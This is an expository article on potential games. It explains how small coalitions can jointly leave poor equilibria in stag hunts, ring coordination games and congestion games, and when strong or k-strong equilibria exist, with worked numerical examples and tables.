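# Small-group deviations and private agreements in potential games: escaping poor equilibria, and when the agreements hold

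## Potential games and why their equilibria can be poor

A potential game is a game in which one function, the potential, describes every player's incentive to change strategy alone. Economists use such games to model crowding on shared facilities, the spread of new technologies and the way countries line up in alliances. Every finite potential game has at least one stable outcome, which makes the class convenient to study. That outcome may still be bad for everyone, and no player can escape it alone. A few players switching together sometimes can, but the potential only partly describes the details that determine whether they can and whether their agreement would hold with nobody to enforce it.

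### Two hunters

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's choices. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. The strategies here are pure, meaning that players do not randomise.

The standard small example comes from Rousseau, who described deer hunters who must all stay at their posts, though any of them would run off after a passing hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a boat who get nowhere unless both row. Rousseau gave no numbers, so suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare, and each gets 4 if both choose stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

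A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Stag-stag is one, since a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 1. Hare-hare is one too, since a hunter who switched to stag would drop from 1 to 0. The two profiles with one hunter on each animal are not equilibria, because either hunter would gain by switching to match the other.

One profile Pareto-dominates another if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off. Stag-stag Pareto-dominates hare-hare because both players are better off. A Nash equilibrium is poor if some other profile would make all players better off, or if its total payoff is far below the best possible. Hare-hare is poor by the first criterion, even though each hunter is making the best choice given what the other is doing.

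### The potential, step by step

Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that a family of congestion games, in which players choose among facilities and care how many others use the same one, always has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley extracted the general idea in a 1996 paper. They called a game a potential game if there is a function P of the strategy profile such that, whenever one player switches and the others stay put,

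mover's payoff after − mover's payoff before = P after − P before.

The same function must do this for every player. Monderer and Shapley also proved that every finite potential game is equivalent to one of Rosenthal's congestion games, and *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer* (van Megen, Facchini and colleagues, 1996) starts from this result.

For the two hunters the calculation takes three lines. Only differences in P matter, so set P at hare-hare to 0.

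- One hunter leaves hare-hare for the stag. That hunter's payoff goes from 1 to 0, so P falls by 1, and each mixed profile has P = −1.
- The other hunter now joins. This hunter's payoff goes from 1 to 4, so P rises by 3, and stag-stag has P = 2.
- The same sum with the hunters in the opposite order also ends at 2. Had the two routes disagreed, the game would have had no potential.

A weighted potential is a looser version in which each mover's gain equals the change in P times a fixed positive number specific to that player.

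### Why play settles, and where

When one player switches strategy, P changes by exactly that player's gain. The Nash equilibria are therefore the profiles from which no single player's switch raises P. They are the local peaks of P, if two profiles count as neighbours when they differ in one player's strategy.

Every finite potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so P reaches its highest value at one or more of them, called potential maximisers. No change of any kind can raise P from a potential maximiser, so it must be a Nash equilibrium. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (2026), in *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*, make the same argument for weighted potentials. Many games lack this guarantee. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to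 switch.

The potential also guarantees that players who improve their positions one at a time eventually reach a pure Nash equilibrium (Yildiz 2024, *Potential Games*). Each improving switch raises P, so play can never return to an earlier profile, and with finitely many profiles the switching must stop. It stops only when no player can improve by switching alone. The argument requires players to move one at a time. If one hunter starts with stag and the other with hare, and both best-respond simultaneously, they swap choices and can keep doing so forever.

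The argument doesn't show that play stops at a good equilibrium. From a mixed profile, play ends at hare-hare if the lone stag hunter switches first, and at stag-stag if the hare hunter does. Once at hare-hare, play stays there. Stag-stag has the higher potential, 2 against 0, but every path of single switches from hare-hare to stag-stag passes through a mixed profile with potential −1, and the hunter who switched first would be worse off. Two hunters who switched together would avoid the mixed profile.

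Larger games can have many such equilibria. Konishi and colleagues cite a two-action game with 46 players in which researchers counted 86 pure equilibria. *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (Young, 2016) gives an example that shows how they arise. People sit on a square grid that wraps around at the edges, each with four neighbours, and choose A or B. Two neighbours who both choose A get 3 each, two who both choose B get 2 each, and a mismatch gives nothing. Suppose a two-by-two block of players chooses A and everyone else chooses B. Each member of the block has two A neighbours and two B neighbours, so they earn 6 from A and would earn 4 from B. Each B player beside the block has one A neighbour and three B neighbours, so they earn 6 from B and would earn 3 from A. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though its potential is 12 lower than if everyone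 chose B and far lower than if everyone chose A.

### High potential, high payoffs, high total

With hares worth 1, the potential maximiser is also the profile that both hunters like best, but a potential does not generally measure how good a profile is. In Skyrms's own numbers, a hare is worth 3, while a shared stag is still worth 4 to each hunter and a lone stag hunter still gets 0. The same steps then give a different potential, and its maximiser is no longer the profile that both hunters like best.

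| Profile | Payoffs, hare worth 1 | Total | P | Payoffs, hare worth 3 | Total | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hare-hare | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| one of each | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, 3 | 3 | −3 |
| stag-stag | 4, 4 | 8 | 2 | 4, 4 | 8 | −2 |

Stag-stag still gives both hunters their highest payoff and the highest total, but the potential now peaks at hare-hare. If a hare is worth h, the potential is 4 − 2h at stag-stag and 0 at hare-hare, so the peak moves to hare-hare once h exceeds 2. A cautious hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and h from the hare, and so switches to the hare at the same point. Game theorists call the equilibrium this choice leads to risk-dominant, and in symmetric two-player games with two strategies it is also the potential maximiser. The potential therefore reflects how safe a choice is as well as how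 well it pays.

The same thing happens with any number of players. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, study a stag hunt on a network. A player who cooperates gets 1 − θ for each neighbour who also cooperates and loses θ for each who does not, where θ is the difficulty of the task; a player who stays out gets 0. (Subtract the value of the hare from every payoff in the two-hunter game, divide by 4, and it takes this form, with θ = 1/4 for the hare worth 1 and θ = 3/4 for the hare worth 3.) Up to a constant, they find

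P = (1/2 − θ) × D − M/2,

where D adds up the number of neighbours of every cooperator and M counts the links that join a cooperator to someone who stays out. On a connected network M is zero only when everyone does the same thing. So if θ is below 1/2 the potential peaks where all cooperate, and if θ is above 1/2 it peaks where nobody does. For θ between 1/2 and 1, universal cooperation is an equilibrium that pays every player more than staying out, and the potential still ranks it below universal abstention. The shape of the network makes no difference to this.

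The gap arises because P counts only the mover's gain. When the second of the two hunters gives up a hare worth 1 to join the hunt, P rises by 3, the mover's gain. The partner, who had been waiting alone, gains 4, which P does not count. Konishi and colleagues make the point in general for games built from symmetric pairwise interactions. The potential gives each pair's interaction half the weight it has in total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs, while both count in full what a player gets from a strategy regardless of the others. These individual payoffs can therefore outweigh the interactions in the potential but not in welfare.

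Young illustrates this with a choice between two computers. Machine A is easier to use and is worth 8 to its owner on its own. Machine B is worth nothing on its own but networks better, so each neighbour with the same machine adds 4 for a B owner and only 1 for an A owner. With four neighbours each, everyone gets 12 if all buy A and 16 if all buy B. The potential per person is 10 for A and 8 for B, so it is highest when everyone buys A, even though everyone would be better off with B. The same is true with three or five neighbours. With two, A gives both the higher payoff and the higher potential, and with six or more, B does.

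The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game, and in it the potential rises whenever the total payoff falls. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. If the potential P is 0 at mutual cooperation, the first defection raises it to 1 and the second raises it to 2, while the total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 4. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it has the lowest total payoff. In the stag hunt, by contrast, there is a better equilibrium than hare-hare.

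High total welfare and high payoffs for everyone can also come apart, since a total can rise while some players lose.

### The ring game

The same distinctions appear in a game with more than two players, which is simple enough to use again below. Players sit on a circle, each with two neighbours, and each chooses A or B. Neighbours who both choose A get *a* each from their link, where *a* is greater than 1. Neighbours who both choose B get 1 each, and neighbours who differ get nothing. A player's payoff is the sum from both links. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, credits the circular arrangement to Glenn Ellison's 1993 work. He suggests reading B as a handshake deal and A as a better practice, a written contract with a witness. Two people who disagree about which kind of deal to make get no deal.

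The potential is

P = a × (number of A-A links) + (number of B-B links).

If a player with m neighbours on A and l on B switches from B to A, their payoff changes from l to a × m. The switch creates m A-A links and destroys l B-B links, so P changes by a × m − l, the same amount as the player's payoff.

Everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone goes from 2 to 0. Everyone choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, and it pays each player 2a. *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution* (Newton and Angus, 2013) studies the same payoffs on arbitrary networks and shows that a player prefers A once more than a fraction 1/(1 + a) of their neighbours choose it. On a ring, one neighbour out of two is enough, since a is above 1. Any profile that mixes A and B has a B player next to an A player, and that B player wants to switch, so there are no other equilibria.

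Total welfare here is twice P, because every link gives both ends the same payoff and there are no other payoffs. (Newton and Angus use the total itself as their potential, which has the same peaks.) The ring game therefore avoids the problem in Young's computer example, since all-A maximises the potential, has the highest total and Pareto-dominates all-B. The only problem is that play can get stuck at all-B. The highest total is a times the total at all-B, and game theorists call this ratio the price of anarchy.

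With ten players and a = 1.5, all-B has P = 10. If one player switches to A, P falls to 8. If the others then switch one by one around the circle, P rises to 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10, returning to its starting value once five players have switched. It reaches 12 with nine and 15 with all ten. Each switch after the first raises the payoff of the player who makes it. The first switch lowers that player's payoff by 2, and until a neighbor also switches, the player can regain the 2 by going back to B.

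When nine players choose A and one chooses B, total welfare is 24, compared with 20 when all choose B, but three players are worse off. Seven players get 3 instead of 2, while the two A players beside the B player get only 1.5 and the B player gets 0.

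## How a small group can leave a poor equilibrium together

On the all-B ring, a player who switches to A alone loses 2, but two neighbours can both gain by switching together, even if nobody else does. With a = 2.5, each earns 2.5 from the link between them, compared with 2 before.

### What counts as an improving joint deviation

An improving joint deviation is a simultaneous switch by a coalition that makes every member strictly better off while everyone outside the coalition keeps their strategy. Write x for the profile before the switch, S for the coalition, y for the members' new strategies, and (y, x outside S) for the profile in which members play y and outsiders do what they did before. The switch is improving if

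payoff of i at (y, x outside S) > payoff of i at x, for every member i of S.

Konishi and colleagues use this definition. A coalition may have any number of members. If it has one, the condition describes an ordinary profitable switch, which no Nash equilibrium allows. If it includes all the players, there are no outsiders, and the new profile only has to be better for everybody. The whole population can therefore always leave a poor equilibrium together if another profile would make every player better off. It is harder to establish whether a smaller group can.

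Holding the outsiders fixed means that the members compare two profiles that differ only in their own choices. This makes sense if the agreement is private and everyone chooses once, because outsiders can't respond to an agreement they don't know about. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) also lets a coalition bring about whatever its members can achieve while everyone else keeps playing their part of the original agreement. Members can randomise together, for instance by acting on the same coin toss. If play continues, outsiders may react in ways that help or hurt the coalition, which the definition doesn't take into account.

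Every member has to gain, so a rise in the coalition's total payoff isn't enough. Newton and Angus use a slightly looser rule, under which no member may lose. The two rules differ only when a member is indifferent, which happens at the thresholds below.

Members of the group don't have to switch to the same strategy. In one example from Konishi and colleagues, two players are at different places, and each would get 0.5 more at the other's place if the other weren't there. Sharing a place lowers each player's payoff by 1, so if only one of them moves, that player loses 0.5. If they swap, each gains 0.5.

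### Which groups may form

The definition doesn't specify which coalitions get the chance to act. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies machines, such as surveillance drones and platoons of vehicles, whose designer decides who may coordinate with whom. The designer might allow every group of up to k members, every pair connected by a communication link, or every group whose members all lie within a certain distance of one another. If eight players are linked in a ring, the first rule with k = 2 allows all 28 pairs, but the second allows only the 8 pairs of neighbours.

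Newton and Angus allow only coalitions that have at most k members and are connected, meaning that a path of links within the coalition joins any two members. They reason that communication is difficult in large groups, and that people whose choices affect each other often have occasion to talk. They also point out that a network only makes an agreement possible, since linked people may never coordinate.

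On the ring, it makes no difference whether coalitions have to be connected. Suppose a coalition consists of two stretches of players with no link between them. Payoffs come only from links, so what one stretch does doesn't affect the other's payoffs. If the whole coalition gains by switching, each stretch would also gain by switching alone. The same is true in any game where payoffs come only from links. Requiring coalitions to be connected matters more when everyone's choice affects everyone else, as on a crowded road.

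A group also has to find its joint move. Two people with two strategies each can change their joint choice in three ways, and ten people can do so in 1,023 ways. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) studies this difficulty for whole populations on networks. If neighbours want to match, a computer can efficiently find the profile with the highest potential and the one with the highest total payoff. But finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. In the ring, the joint move is easy to find because the only alternative to B is A.

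### The coalition plays a smaller game

If the outsiders' strategies are held fixed, the group's members play a smaller game among themselves. They have the same strategies as before, and their payoffs are those of the full game given what the outsiders do. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (2024) formally defines such a reduced game, but with the roles reversed, so that a coalition commits to its strategies and leaves while the remaining players continue to play.

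A reduced game may have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, if matching pennies has a third player whose choice affects no one, fixing that choice leaves the other two playing matching pennies, which has no such equilibrium. In a potential game, every reduced game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

1. Define Q, a function of the members' strategies only, as the value of P when the outsiders play what they are already playing.
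2. Let one member switch while the other members stay put. The outsiders are staying put too, so in the full game this is a switch by a single player.
3. The member's gain therefore equals the change in P, which is the change in Q. So Q is a potential for the smaller game.
4. The smaller game is finite, so Q is highest at one or more joint choices. No member gains by leaving such a choice alone, just as nobody gains by leaving a potential maximiser of the full game.

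Every coalition in a finite potential game therefore has at least one joint choice that no single member wants to abandon, even without a contract. The members don't need to calculate it. If they adjust one at a time, they will settle on such a choice, as players in the full game do, though it may not be the one where Q is highest.

This doesn't yet get anyone out of a poor equilibrium. The members' current strategies are already an equilibrium of the smaller game, since no single player gains by leaving a Nash equilibrium, and Q may well be highest there. In that case, the joint choice found in the proof is to stay. To leave and not return, a coalition needs a different equilibrium of its smaller game that gives every member a higher payoff, though Q needn't be highest there. In a coalition of three or more, two members might also gain by breaking away together, a possibility that coalition-proof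 equilibrium takes into account.

### Joint gain and rising potential

In a common-interest game, a coalition that gains always raises the potential P. All players have the same payoff function, which can itself serve as P, so a joint switch that benefits one member benefits everybody by the same amount and raises P by that amount. Ferguson and colleagues study this class of games. Each of their groups picks whatever maximises the common payoff given what the others are doing, which is the same as maximising Q.

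Elsewhere the two can differ, as three two-player games show. In each, the players start at an equilibrium, and both gain if they switch together. The first is the hunters' game with the 4/1/0 payoffs. The second is Robert Aumann's. Crawford (2017), *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, gives its payoffs as 9 each if both hunt stag, 7 each if both hunt hare, and, if only one hunts stag, 0 for that player and 8 for the other. The third is Moreno and Wooders's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 2 for the defector and −1 for the other.

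| | Both stay | One switches (switcher, other) | Both switch | P after one switch | P after both | Gain from going back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 4/1/0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 4 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 7, 7 | 0, 8 | 9, 9 | −7 | −6 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

P is 0 at the starting equilibrium in each row, and at each step it changes by the same amount as the mover's payoff. In Aumann's game, the first hunter to switch goes from 7 to 0, so P falls to −7. The partner then goes from 8 to 9, so P ends at −6. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player to cooperate loses 1. The second also loses 1, because cooperating with a cooperator gives 1 and defecting gives 2.

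P ends up lower in both of the last two games, but the joint move holds only in Aumann's stag hunt. There, a hunter who has agreed to hunt stag and expects the partner to do the same gets 9 by keeping the agreement and 8 by going back to hares. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player gains 1 by going back. Whether the joint move holds depends on how P changes when the second player switches. If P rises at that step, a player who goes back lowers P again and is worse off. The total change in P also includes the first player's switch, which can't raise P when play starts from a Nash equilibrium, so P can fall overall even when the second switch raises it.

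The first step measures how much a hunter loses if the partner doesn't show up, which also matters to the players. In Aumann's game, a hunter needs to be more than 7/8 sure of the partner before the stag is the better choice. With the 4/1/0 payoffs, anything above 1/4 is enough. Aumann doubted that a promise could make the hunters that confident in his game, but if they do believe each other, neither has a reason to go back.

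Moreno and Wooders use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that a joint move which either member would immediately undo shouldn't count against an existing agreement. The coalition here includes both players, so the game between its members is the whole game. Its only equilibrium is for both to defect, so no other joint choice would hold. In a coalition with more than two members, any member might be the one to go back, so the last step has to be checked for each of them.

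#### Why the potential misses part of the gain

In games built from symmetric pairwise interactions, such as the ring, P counts half of what each interaction adds to total welfare. For a coalition the shortfall comes only from interactions between members, because the members' payoffs count an interaction with an outsider once, as P does. So

members' total gain = change in P + change in the value of the members' interactions with one another,

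where the last term counts each pair once. The two hunters with the 4/1/0 payoffs gain 6 between them. P rises by 2, and the interaction between them goes from 0 to 4.

All the members can therefore gain while P falls if their dealings with one another become more valuable. An example in Konishi and colleagues has four players. Players 1 and 2 choose action a and get 1.5 each from being together, while players 3 and 4 choose b and get 3 each. Players 1 and 2 would also get 3 each from being together on b, but each of them would clash with one of the other two players there, which lowers both players' payoffs by 1. If players 1 and 2 move to b together, they get 2 each, up from 1.5. Players 3 and 4 drop from 3 each to 2 each, and P falls from 4.5 to 4. Neither mover wants to go back, since a player alone on a gets nothing. The pair gained by leaving the profile with the highest potential in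 the game.

Konishi and colleagues also find a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose that any two players who choose the same action get the same benefit from each other whichever action it is, and that all members of the coalition switch from one shared action to another. Their benefits from one another then stay the same, so the extra term is zero and their total gain equals the change in P. Such a coalition can't gain by leaving a potential maximiser. In the general model, some players count for more than others, and the members' gains have to be weighted accordingly. The ring game fails the condition because A-A links give higher payoffs than B-B links.

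### Eight players on a ring

When eight players on the ring all choose B, each gets 2, and P is 8, one for every link. Nobody can get more than 2 from B, so in any improving joint deviation every member switches to A.

Take two neighbours first, with the other six fixed on B. Their smaller game has the shape of a stag hunt. If both stay they get 2 each. If one switches, that player gets 0 and the one left behind gets 1, from the neighbour on the far side. If both switch they get a each. P falls by 2 when the first of them switches and rises by a − 1 when the second does, so the joint move changes it by a − 3. This gives three separate thresholds:

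- Above a = 1 the move holds once they have made it, because a member who goes back alone gets 1 instead of a.
- Above a = 2 both members are better off than they were at the start.
- Above a = 3 the potential rises.

At a = 2.5 the pair gains, neither member wants to go back, and P drops from 8 to 7.5. If the pair made the joint choice that maximises Q, they would stay on B.

The two players on either side of the pair now have one neighbour on A and one on B, so each one's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Each can get 2.5 by switching to A alone, without any agreement. When one of them switches, the next player along is in the same position.

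| Players on A | P | Gain to those who have just switched | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 16 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.5 each, switching together | 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 7 | 15 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 20 | 5 | 40 |

The eighth player gains the most because both neighbours are already on A and B would give a payoff of 0. Every player finishes with 5, including those who dropped to 1 on the way. Only the pair's joint switch lowers P. After it, the remaining players switch one at a time, each raising their own payoff, so the argument that single improving switches must end applies again.

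Now suppose a is between 1 and 2. Then only the whole ring can leave B together. Any smaller coalition has a member next to an outsider, who stays on B. That member has at most one neighbour on A after the switch, so switching gives them at most a, which is no more than the 2 they had on B. If all eight switch, everyone gets 2a, which is more than 2.

The smallest coalition that can leave all-B therefore has two members when a is above 2, and otherwise includes every player on the ring. On a ring of a thousand players, its size jumps from two neighbours at a = 2.01 to all thousand players at a = 1.99. At exactly 2 the end members break even, so a group smaller than the whole ring could move under Newton and Angus's looser rule but not under the strict one.

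A group can be blocked from starting a change that would have survived. Suppose a = 1.5 and three neighbours have somehow ended up on A. The middle one gets 3, the most that anyone can get in this game, and would never agree to return. Each of the other two gets 1.5, and would get only 1 by going back while the middle one stays. So no group can undo the trio, and their neighbours will want to join them one by one until the whole ring plays A. Yet no three players would agree to begin, because the two at the ends would be giving up 2 for 1.5. (Two players on A would be less secure. Neither would go back alone, but they would gain by going back together.)

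### The member on the edge

At a = 1.5, if six adjacent players out of the eight switch, the payoffs of the four in the middle rise from 2 to 3. The payoffs of the two at the ends fall from 2 to 1.5, and either of them can block the deal. The switch would raise P from 8 to 8.5 and total payoff from 16 to 17, but the group can't agree to it. At a = 2.5 the opposite happens, because a pair gains by switching together even though P falls.

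For a stretch of m neighbours, with m anywhere from 1 to 7, the change in P is

(m − 1) × (a − 1) − 2.

The stretch always breaks two links, one at each end, and raises the value of the m − 1 links inside it from 1 to a. A longer stretch has more upgraded links but still only two broken ones, so for any a above 1 the potential rises once the stretch is long enough, provided the ring has room for it. Lengthening the stretch doesn't help the members at its ends, because each still has one link inside it and one outside.

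Newton and Angus give the condition for any network. A player with d neighbours, s of them in the coalition, gets d at all-B and a × s after the switch, and so gains only if a is greater than d/s. The coalition can leave if every member gains, so the member with the smallest share of links inside the group sets the threshold. On the ring, an end member has half its links inside the group, which gives the threshold of 2. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, two adjacent players each have only a quarter of their links inside the pair and need a above 4. Each member of a two-by-two block has half, so the block can leave once a is above 2, but its switch raises P only if a is above 3, as for the pair on the ring.

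Newton and Sercombe (2020), in *Agency, potential and contagion*, treat joint decisions and rising potential as separate forces that can spread an innovation. They relate joint decisions to a group's cohesion, which is the smallest share of any member's links that stay inside the group. They relate potential to close-knittedness, which pools the links of several members, so a well-connected member can make up for a badly connected one. Agreements don't allow this pooling unless members can compensate each other, because anyone can refuse. It also matters which people can act together. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) reports Reich's argument that once groups can coordinate among themselves, the cohesion of sets of those groups matters, rather than the cohesion of sets of individuals.

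At a = 2.5, the end members of a pair on the ring still gain from switching, and their switch makes A the better choice for the next player. The coalition needs only enough members for them to gain from switching together. Everyone else who has to change does so later, individually, without having promised anything. If the switch did not spread this way, the agreement would have to include every player who must change to reach the better equilibrium, or new groups would have to form along the way. On the grid with a between 2 and 3, for example, a B player next to the block of four gets a from playing A and 3 from playing B, and so stays on B until somebody else agrees to switch too.

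Small groups don't always move towards the better outcome. In the equilibrium on Young's grid where only a two-by-two block plays A, the four members have an improving joint deviation: they can return to B together and go from 6 to 8 each. No smaller part of the block has one. If three return to B and one stays, two of the three are next to the one who stayed and still get 6. The equilibrium the four reach, all-B, is also poor, since everyone would get 12 if all played A. Newton and Angus find that local coalitions can slow a population's move to the efficient choice as well as speed it up, and one reason is that groups like this one reverse early adoption of it.

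## Strong and k-strong equilibrium, and which potential games have one

Whether an equilibrium lasts depends on which groups of players can act together. A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, is a strategy profile from which no coalition of any size has an improving joint deviation. In a k-strong equilibrium, no coalition of at most k players has such a deviation. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 1 and a strong equilibrium when k equals the number of players.

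Raising k can only shrink the set of k-strong profiles, because a profile that is stable against deviations by groups of up to three players is also stable against deviations by pairs. On the eight-player ring with a = 2.5, all-A and all-B are both Nash equilibria, but two neighbours both gain by switching together from all-B, so only all-A is 2-strong. With a = 1.5, all-B is 7-strong but not 8-strong. All-A is strong whenever a is above 1, since every player already gets the highest possible payoff.

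No other profile can make everyone better off than a strong equilibrium does, because the whole population is one of the coalitions that could deviate. If k is smaller than the population, a k-strong equilibrium can still leave everyone worse off than another profile would, as all-B does at a = 1.5.

Checking whether a profile is a k-strong equilibrium means comparing it with every joint choice of every group of up to k players. With twenty players and two strategies each, this takes at most 9,920 comparisons for k = 3 and about 3.5 billion for k = 20.

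### Why every member has to gain

Andelman, Feldman and Mansour's *Strong Price of Anarchy* uses three jobs and two identical machines to show why the definition requires every member of a deviating group to gain. Each job belongs to a different player and adds one unit of load to its machine, and each player's cost is the total load on the machine running their job. In equilibrium, two jobs share a machine at a cost of 2 each, and the third runs alone at a cost of 1. If one of the pair moves to the other machine, its owner's cost is still 2 because it again shares with another job. The move benefits only the owner of the job left behind, whose cost falls to 1.

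This isn't an improving joint deviation, because the mover doesn't gain, and all six equilibria of the game are strong. But if a group may act whenever one member gains and none loses, the two players who share a machine can form a coalition in which one moves and the other stays put, and no 2-strong equilibrium is left. The new profile has the same structure as the old one, so these moves can continue forever. Van Megen and colleagues call a profile that also resists these looser deviations a strictly strong equilibrium, and they give another three-player game that has strong equilibria but no strictly strong one.

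Under the strict rule, where every member must gain, members who keep their strategy make no difference. They can leave the coalition without changing anyone's payoff, and the others still gain.

A group can break more profiles if its members may randomise. A single player who gains by randomising must also gain from one of the strategies in the mix, so checking pure strategies is enough for Nash equilibrium. A group may be able to gain only by randomising. If one joint move gives two members +3 and −1, and another gives them −1 and +3, neither benefits both, but a coin toss between them gives each +1 on average. Andelman and colleagues show that with at least five identical machines, and more than three times as many identical jobs, no strong equilibrium remains once groups may randomise.

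### When only some groups may form

Other versions restrict which players may act together, not just how many. In a partition equilibrium, the modeller divides the players into separate groups in advance, and only those groups may move. In a considerate equilibrium, the players belong to a social network. Only groups whose members all know one another may move, and they pass up any move that would hurt an acquaintance of a member. In a third version, Newton and Angus allow connected groups of up to k players to move.

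On the eight-player ring with a = 2.5, these rules differ on whether a pair can leave all-B. Each pair can if the modeller pairs neighbours, but none can if the modeller pairs each player with the one opposite, because both members would get nothing from A. If the ring is also the social network and the players are considerate, two neighbours who would gain by switching stay on B, because the player on either side of them would fall from 2 to 1. Everyone therefore stays at 2, although those two outside players would have ended up with 5 once A had spread.

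In *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) let groups overlap instead of dividing the players up, because an overlap connects decisions in parts of a system that have no direct contact. Whatever rule decides which groups may deviate, allowing fewer groups never removes an equilibrium and may add some. A game with a strong equilibrium therefore has an equilibrium under all these restrictions.

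### Potential games without one

Every finite potential game has a Nash equilibrium, but some have no strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues give the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players gain by switching to cooperation together, so the game has no 2-strong equilibrium. The players can alternate for ever between defecting one at a time and returning to cooperation together. The proof that improving moves must end doesn't rule this out, because it covers only moves by one player at a time.

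Games in which people only want to match can also lack a strong equilibrium. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) studies players on a network who each pick a colour from their own list and get 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. The players could be customers choosing among phone companies, not all of which serve everybody. The potential is the number of links whose ends match, and total payoff is twice that, as in the ring game.

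These games always have a 2-strong equilibrium. By the sum given earlier, a deviating group's total gain equals the change in P plus the change in the value of the links among its members. Payoffs are whole numbers, so two players who both gain must gain at least 2 between them. They share at most one link, and its value can rise by at most 1, so P rises by at least 1 at every such move. P can't rise forever, so improving moves by pairs and single players must end, and the profile where they end is 2-strong.

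If three players all gain, their gains total at least 3. But if all three are linked to each other, and none of those links matched before and all match afterwards, P needn't rise. Apt and colleagues use this to build a game with no 3-strong equilibrium. Six players sit at the corners of an octahedron, which has eight triangular faces, and each has two colours to choose from. The colour lists allow four of the faces to take a single colour, but only one face at a time, because any two of these faces share a corner. Four more players each have only one available colour and one link.

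Suppose players 1, 3 and 4 start on red, 2 and 6 on yellow, and 5 on green. Groups of three can then move as follows.

| Group | Moves to | Payoffs before | Payoffs after | P after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5 | blue | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
| 1, 5, 6 | green | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
| 2, 3, 6 | yellow | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 4 | red | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |

P is also 7 at the start, and the fourth move brings everyone back to where they began. At each step the three members gain 3 in total and the others lose 3. The cycle alone doesn't rule out a 3-strong equilibrium at some other profile. Apt and colleagues rule this out by checking all the profiles, using the symmetry of the octahedron to reduce the number of cases, and finding at each one a group of at most three players that gains by deviating.

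They also show that a joint move can fail to raise P only if the group contains a loop of links, none of which matched before the move and all of which match after it. A network therefore always has a strong equilibrium if it has no loops or if the players use only two colours. With two colours, each mover switches to the other colour, which doesn't change whether any two members match. The links inside the group keep their value, so P rises by the group's total gain.

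The same authors also give an eight-player game that has a 4-strong equilibrium but no 5-strong one, and they leave open for which other sizes this can happen. If every player in that game may also choose one new colour, the profile in which they all choose it is a strong equilibrium. Improving moves by groups can still cycle among the old colours, so a game can have a strong equilibrium that a sequence of improving moves never reaches.

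### Common interests and crowded facilities

In a common-interest game, the profile with the highest common payoff is k-strong for every k, since no group can improve on it. Ferguson and colleagues note that the same argument works for any collection of permitted groups. Every improving joint deviation raises the common payoff, so a sequence of them must end. The profile where it ends may be only a local optimum unless everyone can move together. A k-strong equilibrium, for example, has the highest common payoff among the profiles that differ from it in at most k players' choices.

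Van Megen and colleagues study a very different class of games, which model crowding, such as bees choosing flowers or migrants choosing a country to work in. Each player picks exactly one facility from the same list. Everyone at a facility gets the same payoff, which depends only on the number of users and never rises with it. In these games the Nash equilibria, the strong equilibria and the potential maximisers are the same profiles, so no group can improve on any equilibrium.

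To see why, suppose a group leaves a Nash equilibrium and every member gains. If some facility ends up with more users than before, a member who moved there could have moved alone and found it no more crowded than it is after the group moves. That member would have gained alone, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. So no facility has more users than before, and since the number of players is the same, none has fewer. The members have therefore only exchanged places and payoffs, so the member who had the highest payoff can't have gained.

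For each facility, the potential adds up the payoff one user would get, the payoff each of two users would get, and so on up to the actual number of users. An example with four players and three facilities has the following payoffs.

| Users | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility f | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Facility g | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Facility h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The highest potential is 14, the sum of the four largest numbers, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The 2 can come from f or from g, so the players may split three and one or two and two. In a Nash equilibrium no player gains by moving, so the last number used at each facility is at least as large as the next unused number at any other. The players are therefore using the four largest numbers, and every Nash equilibrium maximises the potential.

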